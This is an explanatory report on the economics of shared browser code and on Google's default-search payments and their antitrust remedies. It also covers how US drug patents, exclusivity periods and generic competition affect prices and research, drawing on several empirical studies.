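Renewed investment did not restore Microsoft's lead. Slivka points out that Microsoft never offered Internet Explorer for the iPhone or Android as people began to browse on phones. Microsoft introduced a new browser, Edge, in 2015 and replaced Edge's own engine with Google's in early 2020.

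## Who pays for browser development now that Chromium is free?

Microsoft's Edge uses Blink, the browser engine in Chromium, which is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. A browser engine turns web code into a working page, and several browsers can share one. Chromium also includes most of the other code a browser needs, and companies can use all of it in closed commercial products. Haese and Peukert explain in *Open at the Core* (2025) that the licence mainly requires companies to keep the copyright notices and not to use contributors' names as endorsements without permission.

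A company that builds a browser on Chromium adds its own interface, accounts and services to the shared code. It can switch features off, add others and choose its own release dates. The Brave browser, for example, blocks advertisements and trackers by default. The company has to keep importing changes from Chromium because they include security fixes. It can also propose changes to Chromium, which at least two reviewers must approve. Developers outside Google can become reviewers, but Google leads the project.

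### Why Opera and Microsoft gave up their engines

In February 2013, the Norwegian company Opera announced that it would switch from its own browser engine, Presto, to Chromium. It argued that its engineers could achieve more by improving a shared engine and Opera's own features than by maintaining a separate engine. Opera continued to work on engines after dropping Presto, and ten years later it was the fourth-largest contributor to Chromium outside Google, according to Igalia's *Analyzing Codebase Contributions* (2023).

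Microsoft first tried to catch up by writing a new engine for Edge, but the browser still supported fewer web features than its main rivals. On 6 December 2018, Microsoft announced it would rebuild Edge on Chromium, and it released the new version on 15 January 2020.

Haese and Peukert suggest several reasons for Microsoft's switch to Chromium. Web developers already had to make their sites work with Chromium and with WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, so they had little incentive to support a third engine with few users. Chromium also offered a quick way to close Edge's gap in features. And a more popular Edge would help Microsoft promote its search engine and office software, which complement the browser.

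Microsoft's switch to Chromium closed Edge's gap with Chrome. Just before the switch, Edge lacked 126 web features that Chrome supported and had 17 that Chrome didn't. The first Chromium-based Edge had almost all of the 126, but Microsoft had dropped 16 of the 17. The average time between Edge releases fell from 203 days to 53.

Other results were less impressive. The new Edge took more than a second longer to load a pair of test pages. Haese and Peukert estimate that its market share rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to browsers not based on Chromium, but by only 1.8 points compared with the old Edge. Some of the new users came from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's combined share did not change significantly.

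After moving Edge to Chromium, Microsoft no longer had to pay for an engine that only it used. The saving is unknown because Microsoft does not publish a browser budget. It still develops Edge's interface and built-in AI assistant, and it now contributes regularly to Chromium.

### Who writes the shared code

Google does most of Chromium's development. It made more than 100,000 commits (accepted sets of changes to the code) in 2024, about 94 percent of the total, according to *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025). Microsoft was the largest outside contributor in 2025, followed by Igalia, a software consultancy, according to Igalia's *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025* (2026). Clients pay for some of Igalia's browser work, and Igalia funds some itself.

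Each outside contributor makes a small share of Chromium's commits. In early 2023 Igalia made about 42 percent of the commits from outside Google, Microsoft 16 percent, Intel 12 percent and Opera 5 percent, according to the blog post *Igalia* (2023). If outsiders made 6 percent of all commits that year, as they did in 2024, Igalia made about 2.5 percent of the total and Microsoft about 1 percent. The fifth-largest outside contributor in 2023 was an individual, Ho Cheung.

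Haese and Peukert tested whether Google or other contributors did less once Microsoft joined. The table converts their regression results into commits on a typical day. The regression uses logarithms, so these figures are lower than simple averages.

| Contributors | January 2016 to announcement | Announcement to first release | After first release, to end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 132 | 129 | 139 |
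| Microsoft | 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Everyone else | 8.3 | 10.8 | 8.9 |

Google kept up its work on Chromium, and Microsoft added a little. Compared with the engines of Firefox and Safari, Chromium received 19 percent more commits while Microsoft was preparing its new browser, but the later difference was not statistically significant. Commits are only a rough measure of investment, since a commit can be anything from a typo correction to a major feature.

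Maintaining Chromium alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to thenote.app's summary of Google's announcement. In January 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Opera started a fund for Chromium development, which the non-profit Linux Foundation manages. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) called the timing "canny", as the American government was then trying to make Google sell Chrome.

The three remaining major engines are Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko, which Firefox uses. Blink began as a copy of WebKit, and Google has developed it separately since 2013. Volunteers and companies are also developing an independent engine called Servo, but no widely used browser runs on it. Igalia was the largest contributor to Servo in 2024, according to *Igalia* (2024).

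Companies therefore kept investing in browser engines, but fewer paid for their own. Opera and Microsoft could contribute to Chromium for much less than the cost of a complete engine, and web developers had fewer engines to test their sites on. But independent ideas were lost when Microsoft kept only one of the features unique to Edge. Haese and Peukert note that abandoning so much earlier work could reduce engineers' incentive to develop new features. Mozilla warned in 2018 that Microsoft's switch would reduce competition and give Google more power over the web.

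### Google's payments to Apple and Mozilla

Google also helps pay for the browsers that compete with Chrome by giving their makers a share of its advertising revenue in return for making Google the default search engine. By 2021 it was paying browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion a year, almost four times its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

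Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to court records. Apple can spend this money as it likes, and its hardware profits could pay for WebKit, Safari's browser engine, without it. Google began paying to be the exclusive default in 2005, when it feared that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose other defaults while keeping its share of the revenue, and Google refused.

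Mozilla has far less choice. Its finance chief testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the company's revenue, and that about 85 percent of Firefox's revenue came from Google. That means Google supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's income. Firefox's engine, the only major one not owned by Google or Apple, therefore depends on Google's search profits.

Google's payments to be the default search engine may support investment in browsers while discouraging it in search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its default agreements. About half of American searches went through the defaults these agreements covered, which left competing search engines with less of the data they needed to improve and gave companies less reason to enter the market or invest in it.

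### What the court did about Chrome and the payments

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome and said that the government had overreached in asking for the sale, according to the opinion reprinted in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025). Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't require partners to keep its products in place for more than a year, or stop them from distributing rival search engines, browsers or AI products. It must also share some search data with competitors. PPC Land reports that the remedies last six years.

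Mehta recognized that browser makers would probably stay with Google because it could pay them the most. He rejected a ban on payments because it might harm Google's partners and, through them, other markets. The government argues that he should first have decided whether competition in search could recover without a ban.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 (Mulholland, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Their appeal asks the court to reconsider the payment ban but does not ask for a sale of Chrome. The department argues that the matter is urgent because Google could use its monopoly profits to hold off competition from AI products. Google and the government jointly asked for a hearing as early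 as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Mozilla supports Mehta's decision on payments, saying that a ban could force it and other independent developers to leave the browser market (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Mozilla has a financial interest in saying so. It could also sell the default position to another search company, such as Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Mozilla made such a deal with Yahoo in 2014, but other companies might offer much less if they did not have to outbid Google.

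### New browsers on a free engine

In 2025 AI companies began releasing browsers built on Chromium, which meant they did not have to write their own engines first. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, launched Comet in July, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October. Both browsers can answer questions about the page a person is viewing and carry out some tasks on websites.

These launches fit the idea that a free layer lowers the cost of entering the layer above it, but they don't show how many companies would have entered without Chromium. OpenAI and Perplexity had plenty of money from investors, and new browsers were common long before theirs. More than a hundred have entered the market since 1990, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017).

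Free code also does not bring users. In August 2025, a month after launching its Comet browser, Perplexity made an unsolicited $34.5 billion offer for Chrome. It already had free access to most of Chrome's code, so the offer was largely for Chrome's users and the searches they make. Google did not sell, and the offer is weak evidence of Chrome's market value because Perplexity would have needed outside investors to pay for it. But it suggests that the open-source project never included the most valuable part of Google's browser business.

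### Competition and security patches

Competition from Firefox and Chrome pushed Microsoft to make a faster browser with more features. It may have a different effect on how quickly companies fix security flaws, because users notice a slow fix less easily than a missing feature. Jo studied this by measuring how long browser makers took to release a patch after learning of a flaw.

Jo's model assumes that browsers are free and that companies compete for users through security. Each company's level of security is

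s = √[(1 − B) · (n − 1)/n² · a/φ]

where n is the number of companies, B the share of users who would never switch, a the revenue from each user and φ the cost of improving security. A monopolist invests nothing, because better security would not bring it any new users. Security is highest with two companies. As more enter, each has a smaller share of the market and gains less from an improvement, so it invests less.

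In the model, a company spends φs²/2 on security. If the number of companies falls from four to two, each remaining company spends a third more, but the industry as a whole spends a third less. Users are still better protected, because each benefits only from the security of the browser they use.

The 2017 version of the study tests the model on 586 cases in which a browser maker patched a flaw between 2007 and 2016. About three-quarters involved Internet Explorer. Security-research programmes had reported the flaws, so it is known when each company learned of them. The average patch took 100 days.

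Jo measured market concentration by the number of browser makers with more than 0.5 percent of the market, which ranged from four to eight, and by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all market shares, and it is higher when a few companies dominate. Jo adjusted for the type and severity of each flaw, the age of the software, the company and the general trend over time.

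Companies released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Similarly, an increase of 0.1 in the index corresponded to patches about eight days sooner in the simpler of Jo's two statistical models.

This benefit weakened when the company had more than 40 or 50 percent of the market. In Jo's other model, a company with at least 40 percent took about twice as long to patch as a smaller one when there were four browser makers, but about the same time when there were seven. Dominance therefore seems to slow patching mainly when there are few alternatives. In the simpler model, dominance had no statistically significant effect, so this result is less certain than the five-day difference.

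The published version, Jo's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), uses patches from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same main conclusions. Both versions study one market, where the number of competitors changed slowly, so other changes in the industry could explain part of the result. Patch speed also measures only one kind of care, not how much a company tested its browser before release or how many flaws it prevented.

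*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws in other software that affected different numbers of companies, and found that competition speeds up patches. A company that shares a flaw with a competitor may look bad if the competitor fixes it first. Jo instead measured the number of companies in the market, so both results can be correct.

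Public deadlines may affect how quickly companies patch flaws more than the number of competitors does. In Jo's data, companies patched flaws almost 50 days sooner when the details became public by the reporting programme's deadline. But the programmes often published details after a patch came out, so quick patches leading to early publication may explain some of this difference.

Microsoft's move to Chromium drew more attention to the shared code. Haese and Peukert found that the number of people credited with reporting flaws in Edge rose by 271 percent relative to Firefox and Safari after Microsoft released the Chromium version. Microsoft had started paying for such reports in August 2019, which probably explains much of the increase. Microsoft and Google also fixed more flaws, but this could be because researchers found more of the existing ones or because the code contained more.

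Sharing an engine also spreads its flaws. DFRLab's *Homogeneity and Concentration in the Browser* (2023) warns that when several browsers depend on the same technology, one weakness can affect many users at once. A fix to Chromium can protect all of these browsers, but only after each company adds it to its own browser and users install the update.

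## How does a drug lose its protection, and how do companies defend its revenue?

American law protects a new medicine for a limited time, so a company that wants to copy it has to wait, whereas Google could give away a phone system or a browser as soon as it was ready. For most medicines, the rules come from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which made generics much cheaper to bring to market and gave new drugs extra protection. The act covers small-molecule drugs, which companies generally make by chemical synthesis rather than from living cells.

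### From patent to open competition

A drug company usually applies for a patent early in development. The patent lasts 20 years from the application, but the company cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it based on clinical trials. *Patent cliff and strategic switch* (Song and Han, 2016) cites an industry estimate that development uses up 12 or 13 of the 20 years, leaving seven or eight for patent-protected sales.

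In practice companies keep generics off the market for longer, partly by obtaining more patents. *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2021) covers drugs that first faced generics between 2017 and 2019. These drugs had been sold without generic competition for an average of 14.1 years, or 13.0 years for those with annual sales above $250 million.

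Approval brings a second kind of protection, data exclusivity. For five years the FDA will not accept an application for a generic that relies on the original company's trials. A competitor could run its own trials, but would lose the main cost advantage of making a generic. A company that obtains paediatric exclusivity gets another six months on its existing patents and exclusivity periods, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*.

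The original company must also list its patents on the drug in a public FDA register, the Orange Book. A generic maker can wait for the patents to expire or file a Paragraph IV challenge, claiming that a listed patent is invalid or that the generic does not infringe it. It can file this challenge after four years of data exclusivity rather than five.

Under the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025), the generic maker then notifies the original company, which has 45 days to sue. If it sues in time, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months unless a court rules for the generic maker sooner. If the court upholds the patent and finds that the generic infringes it, approval generally has to wait until the patent expires. If the case is still running after 30 months, the FDA may approve the generic, and its maker can launch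 it "at risk" of losing the case later.

The first company to challenge a patent successfully gets 180 days during which the FDA cannot approve other generic applications for the same drug. The period starts when the company begins selling its generic, and companies that file on the same first day share the period. After that, any company with FDA approval can sell a generic unless a remaining patent prevents it.

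Generic makers watch these dates closely. They could first challenge the patents on Aubagio, a multiple sclerosis tablet, on 12 September 2016. Sandoz and 21 other applicants filed that day, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Sandoz had also filed five days earlier, arguing that Aubagio's active ingredient was not new and did not qualify for five years of exclusivity. If the FDA had agreed, Sandoz might have had the 180 days of generic exclusivity to itself.

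The FDA first approved generic versions of Aubagio in 2018, but none went on sale until March 2023, as Tavasoli Hozouri, Conrad and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Cost Savings from New Generic Drug Approvals in 2023*. By then, Aubagio had been sold without generic competition for about ten and a half years.

### Twelve years for biologics

Biologics are medicines derived from living organisms, such as antibodies and vaccines. Their copies, called biosimilars, must be highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences, but need not be identical. A 2009 law gives a new biologic twelve years of exclusivity. The FDA accepts no biosimilar applications for the first four years and cannot approve one for another eight (Hickey and Ward, 2024, *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing*).

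Patent disputes over biologics are also harder to plan for. The original company does not have to list its patents when it applies for approval, so a biosimilar maker may not know which ones it faces. The Congressional Research Service's companion paper on biologics describes an optional exchange, the "patent dance", in which the two companies spend six to eight months identifying the patents to litigate.

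*Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2021) found that biologics went a median of 21.5 years without competition, compared with 14.4 years for small-molecule drugs. The sample included only four biologics, so their median is uncertain.

### How quickly prices and market share fall

Prices depend heavily on how many companies make the generic. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019) compared generic prices with the original's price just before generics arrived, for drugs that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017. It used the prices manufacturers received for drugs sold through ordinary pharmacies.

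| Number of generic makers | Median generic price below the original's earlier price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 10 or more | 99% |

The largest discounts are not typical, because 61 percent of the monthly observations involved only one or two generic makers. Drugs that attract many makers tend to have larger markets, so some of the difference may reflect the type of drug rather than the number of competitors. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the US health department's policy office (ASPE), adjusted for lasting differences between drugs and found smaller effects. In Medicare data, prices were about 20 percent lower with three generic makers and 70 to 80 percent lower with ten or more.

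Tavasoli Hozouri and colleagues measured drugs' average prices, across original and generic versions, before the FDA's 2023 generic approvals and a year later. The price of Latuda, a psychiatric drug, fell from $43 a tablet to $0.80, and Aubagio's fell from $305 to $36. But the price of Vyvanse, used for attention deficit disorder, fell only from $12 a capsule to $9, although the FDA approved 13 generic applications for it in 2023.

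The original drug's maker also loses most of its customers. Grabowski and colleagues found that a year after generics arrived, the original drug averaged 23 percent of units sold, and 18 percent among drugs with larger sales. Original drugs that are injected lose customers more slowly. *Factors Associated With Generic Drug Uptake in the United States* (2021), a study of 227 drugs, found that generics made up 70 percent of insurance claims for oral drugs in the first year but 39 percent for injected ones.

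Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor was once the best-selling prescription drug in history. Its worldwide sales were $9.6 billion in 2011, according to the company's annual reports. Generic versions went on sale in the United States on 30 November that year. Lipitor's sales fell to $3.9 billion in 2012 and $2.3 billion in 2013, a drop of about three-quarters in two years. Generics also reached large European markets in 2012, so the American launch caused only part of the decline.

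### Defending sales without a better drug

Companies can patent a drug's formulation, manufacturing process or new uses as well as its active ingredient. These additional patents often expire after the one on the active ingredient. They are easier to challenge successfully, but a generic maker may have to defeat several of them. In 2019, a patent lawsuit with more than $25 million at stake cost around $5 million. Hickey and Ward cite a study in which 78 percent of the drugs with newly listed patents were already on the market.

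Even a short delay in generic competition can be valuable. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* describes four drugs that had no generic competitors for seven to 13 months after their key patents and any paediatric extension expired. One of them, the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, had US sales of $3.1 billion in the year before generics arrived, and that whole year fell after the expiry.

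Some later patents protect real improvements. The original version of the glaucoma drug Lumigan could make patients' eyes so red that they stopped using it, and researchers developed a version with much less risk of this. Defenders of such patents argue that without them, companies would have little reason to pay for this work.

A company can also move patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generics of the old version arrive, a practice critics call "product hopping". It works because a pharmacist generally cannot replace the new version with a generic of the old one if the dose or form differs. According to a lawsuit, Abbott changed its cholesterol drug TriCor from a capsule to a tablet, lowered the dose and bought back capsules from pharmacies. After generic makers copied the tablet, Abbott allegedly changed the dose again.

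Actavis allegedly used a gentler approach with its Alzheimer's drug Namenda. It kept selling the twice-daily version at first, but stopped promoting it and offered a once-daily version at a discount. Companies can count the cost of developing such versions as research in their accounts, even though the work defends an old product.

Another defence is to sell an authorized generic, which is the original drug without its brand name. The original approval covers it, so the company can sell it even during the 180 days reserved for the first challenger. This gives the company a share of the generic market but does not preserve the old price.

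### Paying a generic maker to wait

The original company may instead settle a patent lawsuit by paying the generic maker to delay its launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug earns the original company $1 billion a year without competition. Once a generic launches, the original company earns $400 million a year and the generic maker earns $200 million. A year's delay is then worth $600 million to the original company and costs the generic maker $200 million, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Customers pay the higher price for another year, and no court decides whether the patent was valid.

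The Supreme Court considered such a settlement in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay Pharmaceuticals had sued Actavis and other companies that planned to sell generics of AndroGel, its testosterone gel. To settle, the companies agreed not to sell their generics until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay them millions of dollars, officially for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, argued that the payments were really for delaying the generics.

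A lower court had dismissed the case because the agreements did not keep generics out longer than the patent could have. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. It held that a patent does not make such a settlement immune from antitrust law, since the patent might have been invalid. But it refused to presume that these payments are illegal. Courts must weigh each one under the "rule of reason", considering its size, the legal costs it saves, any services the generic maker provides and any other justification.

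A large payment without a good explanation may therefore be illegal. Companies can still settle by agreeing to let the generic enter the market before the patent expires, as long as the original company does not pay the generic maker to stay out until the agreed date.

### The current patent cliff

When several large drugs lose exclusivity close together, companies face a patent cliff. Hollan (2026) writes in *The Pharma Patent Cliff Explained* that $400 billion in revenue from about 200 drugs is at risk between 2026 and 2030. Burke, Horlacher and colleagues give the same total in *Pharma’s patent cliff exposes a deeper strategy problem*, but for the 12 largest companies between 2026 and 2032, and say it is nearly three times the exposure of the previous seven years. These figures cover all sales that will face competition, and companies will keep some of them.

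Citeline's *The leading culprits* lists the largest products due to lose protection between 2025 and 2030. Its sales figures are for the year before each expiry, so most are forecasts.

| Drug | Company | Expected loss of exclusivity | Sales in the year before ($bn) | Share of company's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keytruda | Merck | December 2028 | 32.6 | 53% |
| Darzalex | Johnson & Johnson | May 2029 | 17.8 | 27% |
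| Eliquis | Bristol Myers Squibb | November 2026 | 14.3 | 31% |
| Jardiance | Boehringer Ingelheim | August 2028 | 11.8 | 51% |
| Ocrevus | Roche | March 2029 | 9.9 | 15% |

Keytruda, Darzalex and Ocrevus are biologics, so their sales may fall more gradually than Lipitor's did. Still, Johnson & Johnson's biologic Stelara lost $1.2 billion in sales to biosimilars in the second quarter of 2025, according to MedPath's *Major Pharma Companies Face Massive Revenue Losses*. Eliquis, a small-molecule blood thinner that Bristol Myers Squibb sells with Pfizer, had global sales of $14.4 billion in 2025. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Thinning revenues* (2026) projects $14.2 billion in lost revenue over six years.

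Companies are developing some replacement drugs and buying others. Pfizer expects expiring patents to reduce its 2026 sales by $1.5 billion and plans 20 pivotal studies that year, including trials of obesity and cancer drugs, according to Zacks' *Pfizer Bets on New & Acquired Drugs to Offset Its LOE Pressure?* Its recently launched and acquired products earned $3.1 billion in the first quarter, 22 percent more than a year earlier.

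In July 2025 Merck was close to buying Verona Pharma for $10 billion, as *The looming ‘patent cliff’ facing Big Pharma* (2025) reported. Analysts thought Verona's respiratory drug could eventually sell almost $4 billion a year, a small fraction of Keytruda's sales. Companies are also licensing more drugs from China. Licensing deals in Greater China rose almost tenfold in value between 2021 and 2025, to $137.7 billion, according to American Action Forum's *The Patent Cliff and the Drug Market’s Innovation Cycle*.

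### Years of warning

Drug companies can make these plans early because they know roughly when copying will begin. They disclose the expected expiry years in their annual reports, and the biotechnology magazine GEN used those reports to list drugs that would soon lose protection. Pfizer bought the drug company Wyeth for $68 billion in 2009, two years before American generics of Lipitor arrived.

Drug makers usually have years of warning before generic competition arrives, even when their patents are challenged. Of the large-selling drugs that first faced generics between 2017 and 2019, 93 percent had been through at least one Paragraph IV challenge, with the first coming on average six years after launch. These drugs had the market to themselves for about 13 years, so their makers typically had about seven years between the first challenge and the first generic.

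The date when a drug loses its protection can still be uncertain. Merck's main US patents on Keytruda expire in 2028, but Bloomberg Intelligence expects the steepest fall in sales around 2033, according to BioSpace's *Merck’s Keytruda Likely Has a Few Extra Years of Dominance*. Competition can also arrive early if the company loses a patent lawsuit or a rival starts selling a copy before the litigation is resolved. But for a period, the FDA cannot approve a copy that relies on the company's trials, and after that the company can still enforce its patents in court. Nokia had eleven months between Google's announcement of Android and the first Android phone, and no comparable period of legal protection from a free competitor.

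## Do drug companies do more or less research when generics threaten them?

Drug companies have years of warning about generics, so they can change their research plans before their sales fall. The threat also varies by company and by disease, and the law has changed at known dates. Economists can therefore compare companies that faced a greater threat with similar ones that faced a smaller one, which they could not do for Sun or Nokia.

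A threat from generics could change the amount of research, its direction, or both. The amount is the total a company or industry does, measured in money or projects, and the direction is which problems it works on. If a company closes a heart programme and opens a cancer programme of the same size, it has changed the direction of its research but not the amount, although an economist who looked only at heart drugs would record a cut.

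Two of the studies below use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The difference between the two changes measures the event's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

### Research spending after the 1984 law

Thakor and Lo, in *Competition and R&D Financing*, studied how the 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act affected drug companies' research and finances. Before the act, generics typically arrived three or four years after a patent expired. Afterwards they took one to three months.

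The economists compared 336 listed drug and biotechnology companies with 99 companies from five other research-intensive industries, including chemicals, computers and aircraft, between 1977 and 1991. They chose comparison companies that had resembled the drug companies before the act in size, profit, debt, cash and research spending. Their equation was, in simplified form,

Y = γ · (drug company, 1984 or later) + controls + company effect + year effect

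where Y is an outcome such as research spending as a share of total assets. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes that both groups shared. What remains is γ, the difference-in-differences estimate.

| Outcome, as a share of total assets | Change relative to other industries | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +2.4 points | 10% level |
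| Property, plant and equipment | −0.4 points | Not significant |
| Cash | +7.6 points | 1% level |
| Debt | −4.0 points | 10% level |
| Debt minus cash | −11.6 points | 1% level |

For a drug company with $500 million in assets, 2.4 points is an extra $12 million a year, about 19 percent of what such a company typically spent on research before the act. Thakor and Lo found a similar result using the logarithm of research spending, so shrinking assets alone don't explain the increase. But without the controls and the company and year effects, the estimate was 12.5 points instead of 2.4, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

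Thakor and Lo explain the increase with a model in which a company divides a fixed budget between existing products and research. Competition lowers the profit from existing products, while patents protect the new ones, so the company moves money into research. This corresponds to the middle row of the earlier worked example, where a free rival takes most of the old product's profit but little of the new one's. Because the budget is fixed, the model cannot represent a company that cuts spending on both existing products and research.

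The model also explains why companies that do more research keep more cash in reserve. They may want to pursue a project with modest early results that outside investors will not fund.

This comparison is hard to interpret mainly because the same act gave new drugs extra protection, which would have encouraged research even without more generics. Thakor and Lo argue that generics had the larger effect, but comparing drug companies with other industries cannot separate the two effects, because those industries experienced neither change. The rapid growth of biotechnology in the 1980s could also have affected the results. However, the results held when Thakor and Lo left out companies that had entered after the act, so new biotechnology firms are less likely to have produced them.

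Comparing drug companies with each other avoids some of these problems, because all of them could get the extra protection. Thakor and Lo measured each company's exposure by the share of its drugs in the most crowded therapeutic classes, where they expected generics to have the greatest effect. The more exposed companies held more cash but did not raise their research spending more than the others (the estimate was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 3.3). If generics had caused the industry's increase, we would expect the most exposed companies to show the largest increase.

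In the half of the sample with lower profits before the act, a company with all its drugs in crowded classes raised research by 5.9 points more than a company with none in those classes. More profitable companies showed no significant change. This fits the replacement effect, but the result comes from only 58 companies and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Fewer patents, worth more to investors

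Thakor and Lo also studied what the research produced in a smaller group of 69 companies. After the act, drug companies received about 17 fewer patents a year than expected based on the comparison group. In a calculation that gives less weight to the largest companies, the number of patents fell by about a fifth. Citations to the patents, a common measure of scientific importance, also fell.

However, the stock-market value of the patents rose. The economists estimated this value from how a company's share price moved when the company received a patent or the patent application became public. They suggest that companies concentrated on fewer, more commercially promising inventions.

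Share prices reflect what investors expect a patent to earn, which may differ from its value to patients. A patent on a new coating for an old pill can earn a company a lot of money if it delays generics. Together, higher spending, fewer patents and fewer citations are therefore weak evidence that the act led to better medicines, though they suggest that companies became more selective about what they patented.

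### Where companies started new projects

*Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) counted the new compounds that each company moved into preclinical testing or the first phase of human trials between 1998 and 2010. It did this within each of 126 therapeutic markets, such as beta blockers or diuretics. The figures here come from the paper's 2022 revision.

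They measured the competition a company faced in a market as

G = generic sales / (generic sales + the company's own branded sales)

with sales in doses rather than dollars. If generic makers sold 60 doses for every 40 the company sold, G would be 0.6. When G rose by 10 percent, the company started 6.7 percent fewer projects in that market the following year. The average value of G was 0.54, so a 10 percent rise takes it to about 0.59.

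For whole markets, a 10 percent rise in generic competition was associated with about 1.1 percent fewer new projects, a result significant at the 10 percent level. Much of the gap between this and the 6.7 percent fall for companies arises because the measure of generic competition averaged only 0.12 in the market data, so a 10 percent rise there is barely more than one percentage point. For a rise of ten percentage points, the estimates imply falls of about 9 percent for the market and 12 percent for the company.

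The same pattern could appear even if companies don't respond to generics. If a company's researchers are doing badly, it will launch few new drugs, and generics will take a growing share of its market as the patents on its old drugs expire. Branstetter and colleagues controlled for each company's recent launches, failures and later-stage trials, but these are imperfect measures of how good its researchers are.

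They therefore also used Paragraph IV challenges to patents, which rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010, partly because of changes in court decisions and regulation. The economists isolated the part of generic competition that they could predict from these challenges and from generic makers' court victories. By this method, a 10 percent rise in G lowered new projects by 12.5 to 13.9 percent. These larger estimates are much less precise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower one runs from about zero to 25 percent. Other methods gave falls of 3 to 4 percent, so 6.7 percent is near the middle of a wide range.

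Three further results make a real response to generics more likely:

- Generic competition had no significant effect on the number of drugs in the second or third phase of human trials. A company that has already paid for the early work has more reason to finish, even if the market has become less attractive.
- New projects did not fall significantly in the markets for epilepsy, depression and psychosis drugs, where doctors are reluctant to move a patient from one drug to another. A cheap generic of one drug therefore takes fewer patients from the others.
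- The fall was almost as large, at 6.0 percent, for drugs that would be the first of their kind. Companies were not merely dropping minor variations on old medicines.

The evidence from epilepsy and depression is the least certain of these because it uses only about 1,600 of the study's 29,500 observations.

A patent stops other companies from copying a new drug, but doctors can still prescribe a cheap generic of an older drug for the same illness. The new drug has to be clearly better to sell at a high price. Thakor and Lo's model leaves this out because it assumes that competition does not reduce the profit from a successful new drug. In a market with many good generics, the new drug could earn so little that the company is closer to the bottom row of the worked example, even though nobody has copied the drug.

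### Research moved to other markets and other kinds of drug

Generics had an estimated effect close to zero on companies that were in the top quarter for product launches in the same market over the previous three years. Most of the reduction in research came from companies with weaker records. Strong companies could still expect to develop something better than the available generics, so they had less reason than weaker companies to switch to another disease.

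As generic competition in a market increased, companies also started fewer chemical drugs and more biologics in that market. American regulators had no simplified approval process for copies of biologics during most of this period, and the first biosimilar did not arrive until 2015. Branstetter and colleagues still found the shift when they compared companies in the same market and year to check whether scientific progress in biologics explained it. They thought their sample might understate the shift because it excluded small research companies with no approved products, many of which worked on biologics.

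Meanwhile, the total number of compounds in early development rose. Branstetter and colleagues conclude that work elsewhere more than made up for the reductions in markets with many generics. This is plausible, but the total could have risen for other reasons, such as new scientific discoveries, and might have risen further without generics. The study provides much better evidence about where companies direct their research than about how much they do in total.

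The change in direction may have helped patients. The first good drug for a disease may be more useful than an additional drug for a disease that already has several cheap treatments, even if developing it is more likely to fail. But companies may also have abandoned chemical drugs that would have had fewer side effects than the generics. Branstetter and colleagues do not try to estimate which effect was larger.

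### What changed when paying rivals became risky

The Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *FTC v. Actavis* made it riskier for drug companies to pay generic makers to delay their products. This weakened one defence against generics but didn't noticeably change how often generic makers filed challenges. Settlements with such payments fell from 40 in 2012 to 14 in 2015, while generic makers continued to file first challenges against about 40 brand-name drugs a year.

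*Paying off the Competition* (Li, Lo and Thakor, 2021) used the ruling to study research by 483 listed companies in 122 disease categories between 2009 and 2016. It treated a company as exposed in a category if one of its drugs there was due to lose regulatory exclusivity between 2013 and 2016. Approvals years earlier had largely fixed these dates, so companies could not have chosen them in response to the ruling.

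The figures below come from a 2024 revision of the study. The initiation rate is the number of early-stage projects a company started in a category, divided by the number it already had there. The suspension rate is the same ratio for projects it stopped.

| Comparison | Change in initiation rate | Change in suspension rate |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and categories | +5.7 points | −2.8 points |
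| Different categories within the same company | +4.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Different companies within the same category | +7.6 points | −2.3 points |

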